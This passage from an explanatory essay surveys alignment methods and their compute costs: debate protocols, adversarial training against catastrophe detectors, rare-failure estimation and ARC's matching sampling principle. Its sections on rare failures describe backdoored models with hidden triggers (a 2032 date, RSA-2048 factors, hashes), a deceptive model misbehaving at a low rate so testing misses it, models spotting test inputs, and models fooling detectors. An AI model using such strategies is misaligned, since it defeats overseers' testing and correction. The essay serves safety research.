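Real people also disagree with one another, so a second theorem allows the oracle to answer at random with fixed probabilities. The bounds then depend on K, which measures how much the final result can change when those probabilities change slightly. An honest debater now needs O(K² T log T) steps, and the judge has to ask people O(K²) times. If K stays constant, the bounds change little, but K can be as large as T, in which case the debater would need about T³ log T steps.

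The number of human judgements can be constant and still be very large. In the published protocol, the judge draws 192*d*² log 100 samples to settle a disputed step, where *d* is at least 150*K*. For *K* = 1, using the natural logarithm, that is about 20 million opinions on a single caffeine study. This sample count was chosen to make a proof work and isn't an estimate of what a developer would need. The version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked with the proof software Lean uses different constants.

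This scheme also requires extra computation after training. Bob still checks Alice's work whenever somebody uses the system, without human help, and the user trusts her answer unless Bob objects. The developer therefore needs computing power for Alice's written-out argument and Bob's check on every answer, whereas the 2018 version could stop as soon as the model had answered.

### Prover-estimator debate

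Writing everything out gives up an attractive feature of debate, the ability to examine one branch and leave the rest of the tree implicit. A programming model, for example, would have to document how and why every piece of its code works. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to following a single branch, but Bob now only estimates how likely each claim is to be true, instead of looking for the flaw.

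Alice, the prover, first answers the question, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the correct answer is "yes". Each round then goes as follows:

1. Alice says whether Bob's latest estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into *q* subclaims.
2. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
3. If these probabilities imply a different estimate for the original claim, Alice gains when she named the direction of the error correctly and loses when she got it wrong.
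4. Alice chooses one subclaim for the next round.

After *d* rounds, a human judgement replaces Bob's probabilities. The stakes rise each round, so an honest Alice can recover earlier losses once Bob's estimates are checked against the truth.

In the logical example above, Bob can say that exactly one of the two assertions is false and that each is equally likely to be. After 20 rounds, he gives each bottom claim about a one-in-a-million chance of being false. Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, so she can't point to a clearly wrong estimate, and she gains almost nothing.

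However, Bob can use the same tactic against the truth. If a true conclusion needs 1,000 subclaims to be true, he can give each a 0.1% chance of being the single false one. Every estimate is then nearly right, yet together they imply that the conclusion is false. To prevent this, the theorem requires Alice's argument to be ρ-stable, meaning that if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, however the errors are related. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of published studies find effective. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion needs all *q* of its subclaims, ρ is *q*.

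When Alice has a stable argument and can answer every subclaim in it, honesty earns her at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average. If she is dishonest, some Bob can hold her average payoff down to 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error η. For a question of length *n*, one debate against this Bob takes

O(*q* · 2³*ᵠ* · *n* · *d*³ / η²)

calls to models like Alice. This is polynomial in *n* and *d* but exponential in *q*. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat *q* as a constant, and for *q* = 10 the exponential term is already about a billion. For a claim that rests on 99 studies, it is about 2.5 × 10⁸⁹. The error η also has to be small compared with Alice's reward for honesty. With ρ = 4 and *d* = 5 that reward is 1/4,096, so 1/η² is more than 16 million.

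The bound is therefore only polynomial, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues claim at most a polynomial improvement over checking the whole argument, and only when ρ is much smaller than *q*. Their proof also doesn't give developers a practical way to build Bob. It constructs Bob by a version of gradient descent that needs the true answers at every step, which would take exponential computation. The proof shows that a reasonably small Bob exists, but developers have to hope that ordinary training finds Bob or an equally good substitute.

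Stability affects how useful the method is more than how safe it is. When no stable argument is available, Alice loses even if she is right, and the system can't use an answer that both debaters know to be true. A builder has to count this as lost performance. Mathematical proofs are the obvious example, since one wrong step can ruin them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving proofs to proof-checking software and using debate for conclusions that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence. The main theorem in an earlier version of their paper was wrong because of its definition of stability, and three of the co-authors found and corrected the error.

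### How much sampling can save

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) replace the estimates with a simpler rule. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. If Bob can show that her conclusion is too sensitive to small errors, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that subclaim. In the drug example, if Alice is lying about the majority, at least a quarter of the studies she calls favourable are not, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of picking a study she mislabelled.

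Over *d* levels, his chance of exposing a lie is at least 1/ρᵈ. The table applies this bound to arguments with five levels and 99 subclaims at each split, so the full tree ends in about 9.5 billion claims.

| What the conclusion needs at each level | ρ | Debates per exposed lie, at most |
|---|---|---|
| A majority, and 66 of 99 agree | about 4 | about 1,000 |
| A majority, and 50 of 99 agree | 50 | about 310 million |
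| All 99 subclaims | 99 | about 9.5 billion |

Sampling saves an enormous amount of work in the first row and none in the last. But even the first row takes a lot of computation. In each debate, an honest Alice answers 99 subclaims at each of five levels, or 495 in all. Exposing a lie with 95% probability could take about 3,100 debates, so checking one answer could require about 1.5 million more from the model. Training doesn't need that much certainty about every question, but fewer debates give developers a correspondingly weaker signal.

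Li and colleagues prove that honesty is each player's best strategy whatever the other does, and that this holds for every question, not just on average. The prover-estimator protocol had neither property. They also prove that no set of rules can do much better. As long as human judgement is a black box, Bob and the judge together have to consult it a number of times proportional to ρᵈ. In the usual setting, *d* grows with the logarithm of the problem's size, so ρᵈ is a power of that size. The overhead would stay below a fixed number only if the arguments needed no more levels, no wider splits and no greater sensitivity as the models grew, which the theorem doesn't guarantee.

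This gives a breaker a case against all three repairs. Suppose a model has learned an answer from long experience, and every argument that people could check is very long and fails if any step fails. Doubly-efficient debate then takes too much computation, because the whole argument has to be written out. The other two protocols can run with less computation, but they reject the true answer. A builder could respond that such cases are rare, or that a stable argument exists for anything a model has really learned. Nobody has proved this, and *Debate update* gives some reason to doubt it, since experts' confidence often comes from experience they can't turn into a step-by-step argument.

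Li and colleagues conclude that further progress requires giving up the black-box assumption. The classical theorems about interactive proofs don't make that assumption, but they need the judge's code, which nobody has when the judge is a person. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) drop the second debater and have one model prove its answers to the judge. According to Li and colleagues, this works if the result survives errors in a small fraction of the judgements, which is a special case of low sensitivity, or if the oracle has a particular algebraic structure. The whole calculation also has to be fixed in advance.

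Experiments with language models have been more encouraging than the worst-case theory. Li and colleagues cite several from 2023 and 2024 in which debate helped some weaker judges assess stronger models more accurately. They also say that DeepSeekMath-V2, a mathematical model from 2025, was trained by a process much like debate, in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism. But better judging doesn't establish how much computation a debate takes relative to the benchmark. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how to train language models to play prover-estimator debate and when messy real-world arguments are stable enough for an honest prover to win.

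## Testing methods that must find or estimate rare failures

Amplification and debate help people judge a given answer. But a model could give good answers in every test and still fail catastrophically on an input nobody tried. To train this behaviour away, developers have to find such an input, or at least estimate how likely the model is to fail. Either task can take far more computation than training the model did.

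### Training against a catastrophe detector

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) distinguish low-stakes settings, where no single action is catastrophic and average performance matters most, from high-stakes settings, where developers must prevent the worst failures. For high-stakes settings they propose adversarial training, in which an adversary generates inputs that make the model fail and developers train the model on them. They tried it on a model that continues stories, using injuries to characters as a stand-in for catastrophe. In AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler explains that his team left the story generator unchanged and trained a classifier to filter its output. The system keeps drawing continuations until the classifier accepts one.

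A filter like this adds computation to every answer. If the classifier accepts half of the continuations, the system runs both the generator and the classifier twice per answer on average. That may be tolerable when the classifier is small. The Alignment Research Center has a much slower detector in mind, such as a group of GPT-5 models that carefully investigate whether the model is doing anything suspicious. If an investigation takes 1,000 times as much computation as the answer, checking every answer multiplies the total computation by 1,001.

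ARC would therefore run the detector only during training. Let M be the model, and let C(y) be 1 if the detector classes the output y as catastrophic and 0 if it doesn't. An adversary controls D, a probability distribution over inputs. The training revolves around one quantity:

E[C(M(x))], for *x* drawn from D

The adversary adjusts the input distribution D to raise the probability that an input from D leads to a catastrophe, while the developers train the model M to lower it. The finished model doesn't need the detector, so it can run as fast as the benchmark.

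ARC calls this approach a fine starting point but not a complete plan. A model smarter than the detector could learn to fool it, which ARC hopes to prevent by flagging outputs that look safe for an unusual reason. Even with a perfect detector, the amount of computation could grow enormously, because the probability of failure may be too small to measure and the adversary may be unable to produce the inputs that matter.

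### How many samples a rare failure takes

The obvious way to estimate the probability is to draw inputs from D, run the model on them and count the catastrophes. If a catastrophe has probability *p*, the first one occurs after 1/*p* runs on average. After 1/*p* runs, a tester still has a 37% chance of having seen none, and needs about 3/*p* runs to reduce that chance to 5%. Estimating *p* to within about 10% takes roughly 100/*p* runs.

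The table uses the most generous figure, 1/*p*. As in an earlier example, it assumes that training the benchmark takes 10²⁶ operations and one run takes 10¹⁵. It also assumes that the detector adds almost no computation and that adversarial training needs 100,000 estimates, one for each model update.

| Probability of catastrophe | Operations per estimate | All estimates, as a multiple of benchmark training |
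|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 10²¹ | 1 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10²⁴ | 1,000 |
| 10⁻¹⁸ | 10³³ | 10¹² |

Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, a talk about work at ARC, argues that a failure with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ on the test inputs can become much more likely when the inputs change. Even such a tiny probability matters because it shows what the model would do in other circumstances.

Sampling is more practical than the table suggests if failures occur at random. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, an essay written under Christiano's guidance at OpenAI, considers a model that passes *n* tests and then runs *m* times in use. If the developer initially considers every failure rate equally likely, the chance of at least one failure in use is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). Reducing that chance to 1% takes about 99 test runs for every run in use. That is a lot of computation, but the ratio stays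 the same however much people use the model.

A model that misbehaves on purpose but can't tell tests from real use doesn't do any better. Its best strategy is to misbehave at a small constant rate, so that the first failure might come after testing. With 99 tests for every real use, this strategy succeeds only about 0.4% of the time. But both calculations hold only if the tests look exactly like real use, and a model that searches for differences may well find one.

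### Triggers that nobody can produce

Hilton describes a model that internally checks on every input whether the year 2032 has arrived. It behaves exactly as its developers want until then, and completely differently afterwards. Testers can change the dates on the newspaper articles they show it, but an intelligent model may detect that the rest of the news doesn't fit the new dates.

In Christiano's version of this, recounted in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, the model misbehaves only if its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, the number from the debate example that nobody can factor. The model can check proposed factors with one multiplication, but the adversary would have to factor the number to trigger the bad behaviour, even if it knew exactly how the model works.

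Hash functions show how fast this gap can grow. A hash function turns an input into a string of bits. The string is quick to compute but very hard to work backwards from. If a model fails only on inputs whose hash starts with *k* zeros, the adversary has to try about 2ᵏ inputs to find one. That is about a million for *k* = 20 and 1.3 × 10³⁰ for *k* = 100, while the model still computes only one hash per input.

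The builder has to name the method and its overhead factor before the breaker chooses *k*, so the breaker can choose a *k* that makes any fixed factor too small. The method is uncompetitive if the developer searches until they find the trigger, but if they stop at twice the benchmark's compute, they deploy a model that still has the trigger in it.

Some inputs that developers can't produce in testing could still reach the model in use. A hash with 100 leading zeros probably never will, but someone who factors RSA-2048 may well publish the result, and the year 2032 will arrive. The dangerous triggers are events that will eventually happen but that developers can't convincingly fake beforehand. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* adds a case in which nobody knows whether a triggering input exists, so the adversary can't show that the model would ever misbehave.

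### Accepting a description of the input

Christiano's remedy is relaxed adversarial training, in which the adversary only has to describe a bad input, not produce it. The description, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", is called a pseudo-input. An overseer then judges whether the model would behave unacceptably on an input that fits the description, and training penalises the model if it would.

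Christiano sets two conditions for this to work. The model must still be able to behave acceptably on every description without much difficulty, and the adversary must be able to find a description that exposes bad behaviour whenever one exists. The first condition excludes a description such as "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", because every model fails on it by definition. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* replaces this exclusion with a penalty based on two probabilities:

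P(an input in use fits the description) × P(the model misbehaves, given that it fits)

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the factors of RSA-2048 turn up while the model is in use, and the overseer is 99% sure that the model would then misbehave. The penalty is the product of these probabilities, 0.099, which is large enough to train against. For "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", the probability of misbehavior given such an input is 1, but the probability that a safe model encounters one is close to 0, so the penalty is small.

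The model has to meet only a modest standard, since honest mistakes and doing nothing interesting both count as acceptable. Christiano hopes that acceptable behaviour "wouldn't make a hard problem too much harder", which is an informal limit on overhead.

The overseer's job is harder because nobody can sample inputs that contain the factors, so it has to work out the second probability from the model's internals. The essay's overseer is an amplified version of the model it oversees, with people taking part at first. This is meant to keep the overseer more capable than the model, but it reintroduces the overhead of amplification. It is also circular, since a misaligned model would be helping to judge itself.

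To avoid this circularity, the essay suggests using an older version of the model that developers already trust. If the overseer later discovers bad behaviour, a binary search through the saved versions can find where it began. With 1,000 versions, this takes about ten checks. Developers then retrain from just before that point. The search takes little compute, but the retraining could repeat most of the original run.

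Describing a trigger takes one sentence, so the RSA-2048 example alone no longer defeats the builder. The breaker can still hide the trigger in the network. Hilton notes that there may be no efficient way to tell whether a network contains a backdoor (a hidden condition that switches on different behaviour) unless someone points it out.

### Estimating a probability from structure

Low-probability estimation relaxes the adversary's task in a different way, by requiring only a distribution on which the trigger has some chance of occurring, however small. In Hilton's 2032 example, testers don't know who will be president, so they choose the name and other details at random, hoping that some combination would set off the trigger. That combination may be far too rare to appear in any sample, but an estimator that examines the network could find three neurons that each detect one detail, and determine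 that the model would misbehave if all three fired at once.

The distribution could even consist of inputs that nobody can generate, such as those that hash to a long string of zeros, as long as the estimator can work from the distribution's definition alone.

The Alignment Research Center gives a numerical example with the same structure. Suppose the detector reports a catastrophe only if three conditions P₁, P₂ and P₃ all hold, and each holds with probability 10⁻⁶. Someone who sees only the detector's verdicts needs about 10¹⁸ runs to observe one catastrophe. But if the structure of the model, the detector and the distribution shows that the conditions are independent, one can multiply their probabilities:

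10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Estimating the three conditions separately takes about 10⁶ runs each, or 3 × 10⁶ in total. At 10¹⁵ operations per run, this reduces the computation from 10³³ operations to 3 × 10²¹, about 0.003% of the computation needed to train the benchmark.

The saving depends on the conditions being independent. If one hidden fact made all three true together, the real probability would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. Three million runs would probably reveal an overlap that large, but they would almost certainly miss a weaker connection that raised the probability from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻¹², still a million times the estimate. So the estimator must justify treating the conditions as independent from the structure of the network, and finding that justification may take a lot of computation.

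### Rare outputs of small language models

In 2024, Hilton and Gabe Wu, who was visiting ARC, tested several estimation methods on small language models with one, two or four layers and roughly a million parameters. Each input was a sequence of independently drawn tokens (words or pieces of words). Hilton and Wu picked a token at random, such as "tree", and treated the model ranking it as the most likely next token as a stand-in for catastrophe. They then used the methods to estimate how often this would happen.

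The researchers chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and gave each method about as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model. Within that budget, ordinary sampling would usually not produce the token that stood in for a catastrophe. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model a billion times, which was feasible only because the models were so small.

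Their best method based on the model's internals was quadratic logit decomposition. Logits are the scores from which a language model calculates the probability of each possible next token. The method runs the model on many inputs, splits each set of scores into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part, so 100,000 inputs give 10 billion artificial sets of scores. One of the parts always lies along a single direction, so the method can use sorting to count the catastrophes without checking every combination. The estimate is accurate if the two parts vary independently, which is the same kind of assumption as in ARC's example.

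The competing methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution where the event is more common and corrects for the difference. Suppose the event requires a token that normally appears once in 10,000 inputs. A tester can make that token appear in half of the inputs and count each catastrophe as 1/5,000 of one. If the new distribution is too narrow, a few rare samples with enormous weights will dominate the estimate. One method used the network's gradients to estimate which tokens would promote the chosen output, and made those tokens more common. Another made a series of changes to an input, using the gradients to favour changes that were likely to promote that output.

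Importance sampling gave the most accurate estimates, followed by quadratic logit decomposition. Plain sampling and a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to the scores did worst. The results varied a lot between input distributions, some of which were probably much harder than others.

These results favour methods that mostly treat the network as a black box, but they don't show which approach would withstand a breaker's counterexamples. Gradients can guide the sampler towards inputs that make the model output an arbitrary token such as "tree", but they give no such help when the trigger is hidden behind a hash. The decomposition method also used only the model's final layer, so the experiments hardly tested whether a deeper analysis of the network would help.

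### The matching sampling principle

After these experiments, ARC turned to simpler networks and to theory. In 2025 the Alignment Research Center stated the matching sampling principle (MSP), the conjecture that an algorithm which uses a network's structure can always estimate its average output as well as random sampling does, with about the same computation. The first version uses five symbols:

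- M is the architecture of a network and θ its parameters. M_θ(*x*) is its output, a number, on an input *x* of *n* random bits. To estimate the risk of catastrophe, one includes the detector in M_θ, so that the average output is the probability of a catastrophe.
- π is an explanation of the network's structure. Its length is at most a fixed multiple of the length of θ.
- ε is the tolerance. A smaller ε demands a more accurate estimate and allows more time.
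- G_M is the estimator for that architecture. It receives θ, π and ε and returns an estimate of the average output.

ARC conjectures that every architecture has an estimator G_M such that, for all parameters θ, some explanation π makes the estimator meet three requirements for every ε > 0:

1. It runs in time O(Time(M_θ)/ε²), where Time(M_θ) is the time for one run of the network.
2. Its squared error is small: (G_M(θ, π, ε) − E[M_θ(*x*)])² ≤ ε² · Var[M_θ(*x*)].
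3. It is mechanistic.

The time and error limits come from sampling. The average of N random outputs has an expected squared error of Var/N, so 1/ε² samples reduce it to ε² · Var. With ε = 0.01, the estimator may take about as long as 10,000 runs. If the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the variance is 0.25, so the estimate may be off by at most 0.005. The principle therefore limits the estimator's overhead relative to sampling.

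### What "mechanistic" means

Sampling meets the first two requirements on average, so only the third, that the estimator be mechanistic, makes the conjecture more than a description of sampling. The Alignment Research Center has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Loosely, a mechanistic estimator derives the average output from the network's structure, whereas sampling relies on unseen inputs resembling those already tried.

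Suppose an estimator receives an explanation that suggests only that a network's average output is 0, then runs the network on 100 of its 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would estimate an average of 1. A mechanistic estimator should return 100/2ⁿ, because it has no structural reason to expect an output of 1 on the remaining inputs. If the network does always return 1, ARC believes that a short explanation of this exists, but the estimator can't use the fact until it receives that explanation.

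As a rough test, an algorithm is mechanistic if it does no random sampling. Hilton said ARC's researchers could confidently classify most algorithms but couldn't yet write down a definition for others to check. This makes the conjecture hard to refute, because the breaker would need to know exactly which algorithms count as mechanistic to prove that no mechanistic estimator exists.

### Why the principle might hold

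ARC reasons that if a network's average output differs from a simple analysis's prediction by too much to be chance, something in the network's structure must explain the difference. For example, a circuit might output 1 when *x*₁ and *x*₂ are both 1 and *x*₂ and *x*₃ are both 1. Mean propagation, a simple method, treats the two pairs as independent and multiplies their probabilities, giving 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. The correct answer is 1/8, because only three bits need to be 1. An explanation that accounts for the shared bit *x*₂ corrects the estimate without running the circuit.

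Other differences are accidents. A circuit might depend on only 10 of its 100 input bits and happen to output 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation then identifies those 10 bits, and the estimator uses its time to try the combinations.

This second circuit also shows why ARC aims only to match sampling. If the estimator has time for 512 runs, it can try half of the combinations and assume that the others split evenly. Over random circuits of this kind, its typical error is about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for sampling. With time for only 10 runs, its typical error is about 1.6 points, compared with 16 for sampling. Knowing the structure therefore reduces the error about tenfold with 10 runs, but only by about half with 512. A principle that covers every network and every ε has to hold even where knowing the structure helps least.

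But an estimator can match sampling and still fail to detect rare catastrophes. If the true probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸ and the estimator has time for a million runs, the error limit allows a squared error of about 10⁻²⁴. An estimator that always returns 0 has a squared error of 10⁻³⁶, so it passes. The limit becomes informative only when the budget approaches 10¹⁸ runs, at which point sampling would work too. ARC hopes that a mechanistic estimator good enough to match sampling on every possible network will do far better on trained networks, because they have so much structure. The principle's usefulness for alignment depends on this hope, which doesn't follow from the conjecture.

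### Preventing the explanation from giving the answer

The first version also has a loophole. The explanation can simply state the network's average output, and the estimator can copy it. To close the loophole, the Alignment Research Center gives the network a second input, the context *c*, and requires the estimator to do well on average over random contexts:

E_c[(G_M(θ, π, *c*, ε) − E_x[M_θ(*c*, *x*)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x[M_θ(*c*, *x*)]]

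E_c is the average over contexts, and E_x and Var_x are the average and variance over *x* with the context held fixed. The explanation may depend on θ but not on *c*. If the context has 100 bits, a list of answers would need 2¹⁰⁰ entries, far more than the length limit on π allows, so the explanation has to contain something that helps with contexts nobody picked in advance.

ARC doesn't require accuracy for every context because *c* could be a program, which the network then runs on *x*. The estimator would have to analyse even the most difficult program without any explanation of it, which is impossible. Averaging over contexts avoids this problem but allows large errors in a few of them, so a developer who worries about one particular context needs a further argument.

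### Intersections of random half-spaces

The first problem ARC solved under this principle was to estimate the probability that a random direction *x* in *n* dimensions has a dot product of at least 0 with each of *k* other random directions v₁, …, v_k. With two directions at right angles, the probability is 1/4, but if they are 60 degrees apart, it is 1/3, so the estimator can't just halve the probability for each direction.

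The task is equivalent to finding the probability that every output of a one-layer neural network is zero, so the *k* conditions are a small-scale version of a catastrophe with many conditions. The Alignment Research Center's algorithm handles the directions one at a time:

1. Start with a function that equals 1 everywhere.
2. Multiply it by a function that is 1 on the positive side of v₁ and 0 on the other side.
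3. Replace the result with the polynomial of degree at most *d* that fits it best.
4. Repeat the multiplication and the fitting for each remaining direction.
5. Calculate the exact average of the final polynomial.

The degree *d* is the largest whole number for which *n*ᵈ ≤ 1/ε². With 1,000 dimensions and a budget equivalent to a million samples, *d* is 2. A polynomial of this degree has about 500,000 coefficients, so the algorithm tracks roughly as many numbers as there would be samples.

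The difficulty is fitting the polynomials fast enough. Sampling takes time proportional to *kn*/ε², or 10⁹ steps per direction in this example. Ordinary regression would take about 1/ε⁴, or 10¹² steps, which is about 1,000 times slower than sampling. ARC avoided this by writing the polynomials in terms of Hermite polynomials, a standard family that suits random inputs of this kind. This reduces the running time to O(*k*(log 1/ε)²/ε²), which meets the limit unless ε is extremely small.

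Hilton reports a proof that the algorithm's error falls at least as fast as sampling's, and an experiment in which it fell slightly faster. In the experiment, one term of the polynomial counted as one sample, although a term takes more computation. The experiment therefore suggests that the algorithm would eventually overtake sampling, but doesn't show how large the budget would have to be.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) extended the method to other random problems, including estimating the probability that a random logical formula is true, and found an algorithm for random networks with several layers. None of these problems requires an explanation, because random directions and weights have no learned structure to explain. When ARC described the half-space result in 2025, it had no solution for directions that a learning algorithm had chosen, and didn't know whether the estimator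 would need an explanation in that case.

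## Testing methods that rely on explaining the trained network

Unlike a random network, a trained one has learned structure, and a mechanistic estimator may need an explanation of that structure to match sampling. The matching sampling principle implies only that a short explanation exists. Developers still have to find it, and the search could take far more computation than training the network did.

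### A short explanation can be hard to find

Even when the right explanation is short, finding it by trying every possibility is infeasible, since there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ strings of 300 bits. Similarly, the factors of RSA-2048 would fit on half a page, but nobody has been able to find them.

An explanation can also be easy to find but useless. The Alignment Research Center's 2026 overview gives the example of AlphaZero, a game-playing network that learned without training data. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine every weight, so a short program describes the whole network. But an estimator that received only this program would have to repeat the training to use it. The overview suggests that the explanation might instead be a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run.

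### Searching during training

Christiano discussed the search problem in a 2022 post for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*. ARC's plan at the time was to define "explanation" formally, find explanations of a model's important behaviours, and check whether a particular output occurs for the reason the explanation gives. Christiano saw no simple argument that the second step was feasible, so he considered it the natural candidate for the main technical risk.

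The explanation can be unreadable, but it has to be specific enough to distinguish a model that predicts a face on camera because somebody is standing there from one that predicts the same image because somebody will fake it. Once researchers have a formal definition of an explanation and a program that checks explanations against it, a computer can score each candidate, and developers can use gradient descent to look for a better one.

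Christiano's simplest hope was that an explanation never needs more parameters than the model. GPT-3, an early large language model, has 175 billion. If an explanation of why it associates "happy" with "smile" needs no more than that, developers could look for the explanation while they train the model:

- If they found the model by trying every possibility, trying every explanation would take no longer.
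- If they improved the model by small random changes, each change to the model would need a matching change to the explanation that is no larger.
- Gradient descent is harder to analyse, but Christiano thought an argument that covers small random changes would probably extend to it.

The argument about trying every possibility depends heavily on the length of the explanation. If the model takes 100 bits to write down and the explanation takes 110, there are 1,024 times as many explanations to try as models. Length matters much less for gradient descent, where the work per step grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. This is one reason the matching sampling principle can allow explanations a few times longer than the network's parameters.

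Christiano also found a case where the simple hope fails. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off according to rules that take perhaps 200 bits to state. A correlation between distant cells may be due to a particular moving pattern of 250 cells, so the explanation is longer than the model. But such a pattern can cause a strong correlation only if it often appears by chance in the random grid. Someone who uses as much computation to look at random cells as the model uses to simulate them should therefore find the pattern.

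He concluded that finding an explanation might never take more computation than finding and running the model. He had no strong argument for this in the worst case and no compelling counterexample. He planned to work first on the question behind the primality analogy, which is whether efficient algorithms can always tell tampering from honest work. He expected that an argument that they can would probably help with the question about explanations too.

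### The "train and explain" conjecture

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center turned this hope into a version of the matching sampling principle that it calls "train and explain". It reads as follows, with a comment on each line:

1. *For every architecture M there is an estimator G_M.* The same estimator has to work for every network with that architecture, however its developers train it.
2. *For every training algorithm T, which turns a random seed s into parameters θ, there is an explaining algorithm E, which turns the same seed into an explanation π.* The seed contains the random initial weights and the random choices of training data, so E can follow everything T does.
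3. *Time(E) ≤ O(Time(T)).* Finding the explanation takes at most a fixed multiple of the time that training takes.
4. *For every tolerance ε, G_M runs in time O(Time(M_θ)/ε²).* This limit, about 1/ε² runs of the network, is the same as in the basic principle.
5. *The estimator's squared error is no larger than sampling's, on average over contexts and seeds.* E may therefore fail on a few unlucky training runs.
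6. *G_M is mechanistic*, in the same informal sense as before.

The third line is the most explicit published form of bounded overhead for training. Here, both algorithms have names, an inequality relates their running times, and the fifth line specifies how good the result must be. Other wordings mention a small amount of extra computation without specifying what it must achieve. If E takes *k* times as long as T, the overhead factor for training is 1 + *k*, so the 100% tax mentioned earlier is the case *k* = 1.

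The estimates require computation on top of that. With the earlier figures, one run takes 10¹⁵ operations, so an estimate with ε = 0.01 takes about 10¹⁹. Adversarial training with 100,000 estimates would take 10²⁴, or 1% of the benchmark's 10²⁶. That is an acceptable overhead, but as with the basic principle, detecting very rare catastrophes depends on the estimator doing much better than the conjecture guarantees.

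The statement is a conjecture. If both algorithms may take unlimited time, it becomes the basic matching sampling principle, which is also unproven. ARC's results for random half-spaces and random networks are solved cases only in a trivial sense, because T returns random weights there and E does not need to do anything.

The first trained network that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) seriously tried to explain has one very wide hidden layer, and gradient descent trains only the layer after it. E would read the record of training and produce tables of coefficients that describe the function the network computes. ARC found that the tables fit within the length limit if the hidden layer has more neurons than the number of samples the estimator has to match, and believed that E could learn the tables alongside gradient descent. But to use the tables, the estimator has to add up an infinite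 series, and in 2025 ARC could do that fast enough only when the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input.

ARC has also considered using a compressed version of the network as the explanation, meaning a shorter program that quickly rebuilds the parameters. The idea is that any structure that misleads an estimator should also make the network compressible. It is unclear whether E would have time to find the compression.

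### Why the explainer watches training

E doesn't study only the finished weights, though it could be much simpler if it did, because of a problem from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe in indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling a program without changing what it does. According to the Alignment Research Center's overview, no polynomial-time observer of the scrambled code can learn more than the program's input-output behaviour. The formal guarantee is a little weaker. If two programs of the same size do the same thing, no efficient observer can tell which of them someone scrambled. Under either description, studying a network's weights would be hopeless in the worst case if somebody could scramble them this way.

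An explainer that observes training can avoid this problem. Suppose T picks two large primes at random, multiplies them, and builds a network that stores only the product and misbehaves when its input contains the primes. Nobody could recover the primes from the finished weights. But E has the same seed, so it can observe the primes T picks and copy them into the explanation. If T ends by scrambling the network, E can keep the version from just before that step.

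However, E can only record information that is available during training. If T copies RSA-2048 from a published list, neither algorithm ever has access to its factors, so the estimator has to work from a description of the trigger.

ARC hopes that whenever a model learns a fact, the explanation will capture it too. The overview mentions a chemical that improves refrigerators but destroys the ozone layer. If a model planned to exploit such a fact, the estimated risk of catastrophe should rise even if no human knew the chemistry. This would answer the objection that defeated amplification, since the estimator would learn from gradient descent without waiting for people to do the science. Developers would probably use the explanation to train the network and then deploy only the network, so answering users would take no extra computation.

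The drawback is that E has to run from the start of training. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, raises this in a footnote to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (Matolcsi, 2025). If a company keeps retraining a base model it made years earlier, ARC might have to ask it to start again. Suppose the base model took 10²⁶ operations and the company now plans to use 10²⁴ on further training. Repeating both stages with an explainer that uses as many operations as training would take 2.02 × 10²⁶ operations, 202 times what the company had planned, even though *k* is only 1.

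### What it would cost to check the explanation

Nothing in "train and explain" requires G_M to check that π is true. The Alignment Research Center considered adding this requirement and decided against it, because the estimator's time limit would have to rise to

O(|θ| · Time(M_θ)/ε²)

where |θ| is the length of the parameters, roughly how many there are.

The extra factor is there because training can select a network for a property it has by chance. Suppose T tries 1,000 random networks and keeps the one with the highest average output. That average will typically be about three standard deviations above what the network's structure suggests, and nothing in the weights explains the difference. E has access to the selection process and can report it, but can't give a short proof, so G_M has to accept the report without one.

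An estimator that does not do so must allow for the worst possible selection. If θ has |θ| bits, T could have selected any of 2^|θ| networks. If these behave like independent random functions, the most extreme average is roughly √|θ| standard deviations from the expected one. The squared error of an estimate based on structure alone is then about |θ| times larger than without selection, and the estimator needs up to |θ| times as long to match sampling.

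For a network with a trillion parameters, this raises the time for one estimate from 10¹⁹ operations to 10³¹. A single estimate would take 100,000 times as much computation as training the benchmark, and all 100,000 estimates would take ten billion times as much. ARC doesn't expect anyone to be able to run a method with this extra factor in practice. The factor also grows with the network rather than staying constant, so a breaker could reject the method for that reason alone.

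ARC argues that checking is unnecessary because the fifth line guarantees accuracy on average over training runs. That seems right as long as developers use the E that corresponds to their T. But they then have to trust a proof about E, because the estimator does not flag false explanations.

### Detecting backdoors

ARC has proved some theorems about how much a defender can learn from a finished model. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a game about backdoors:

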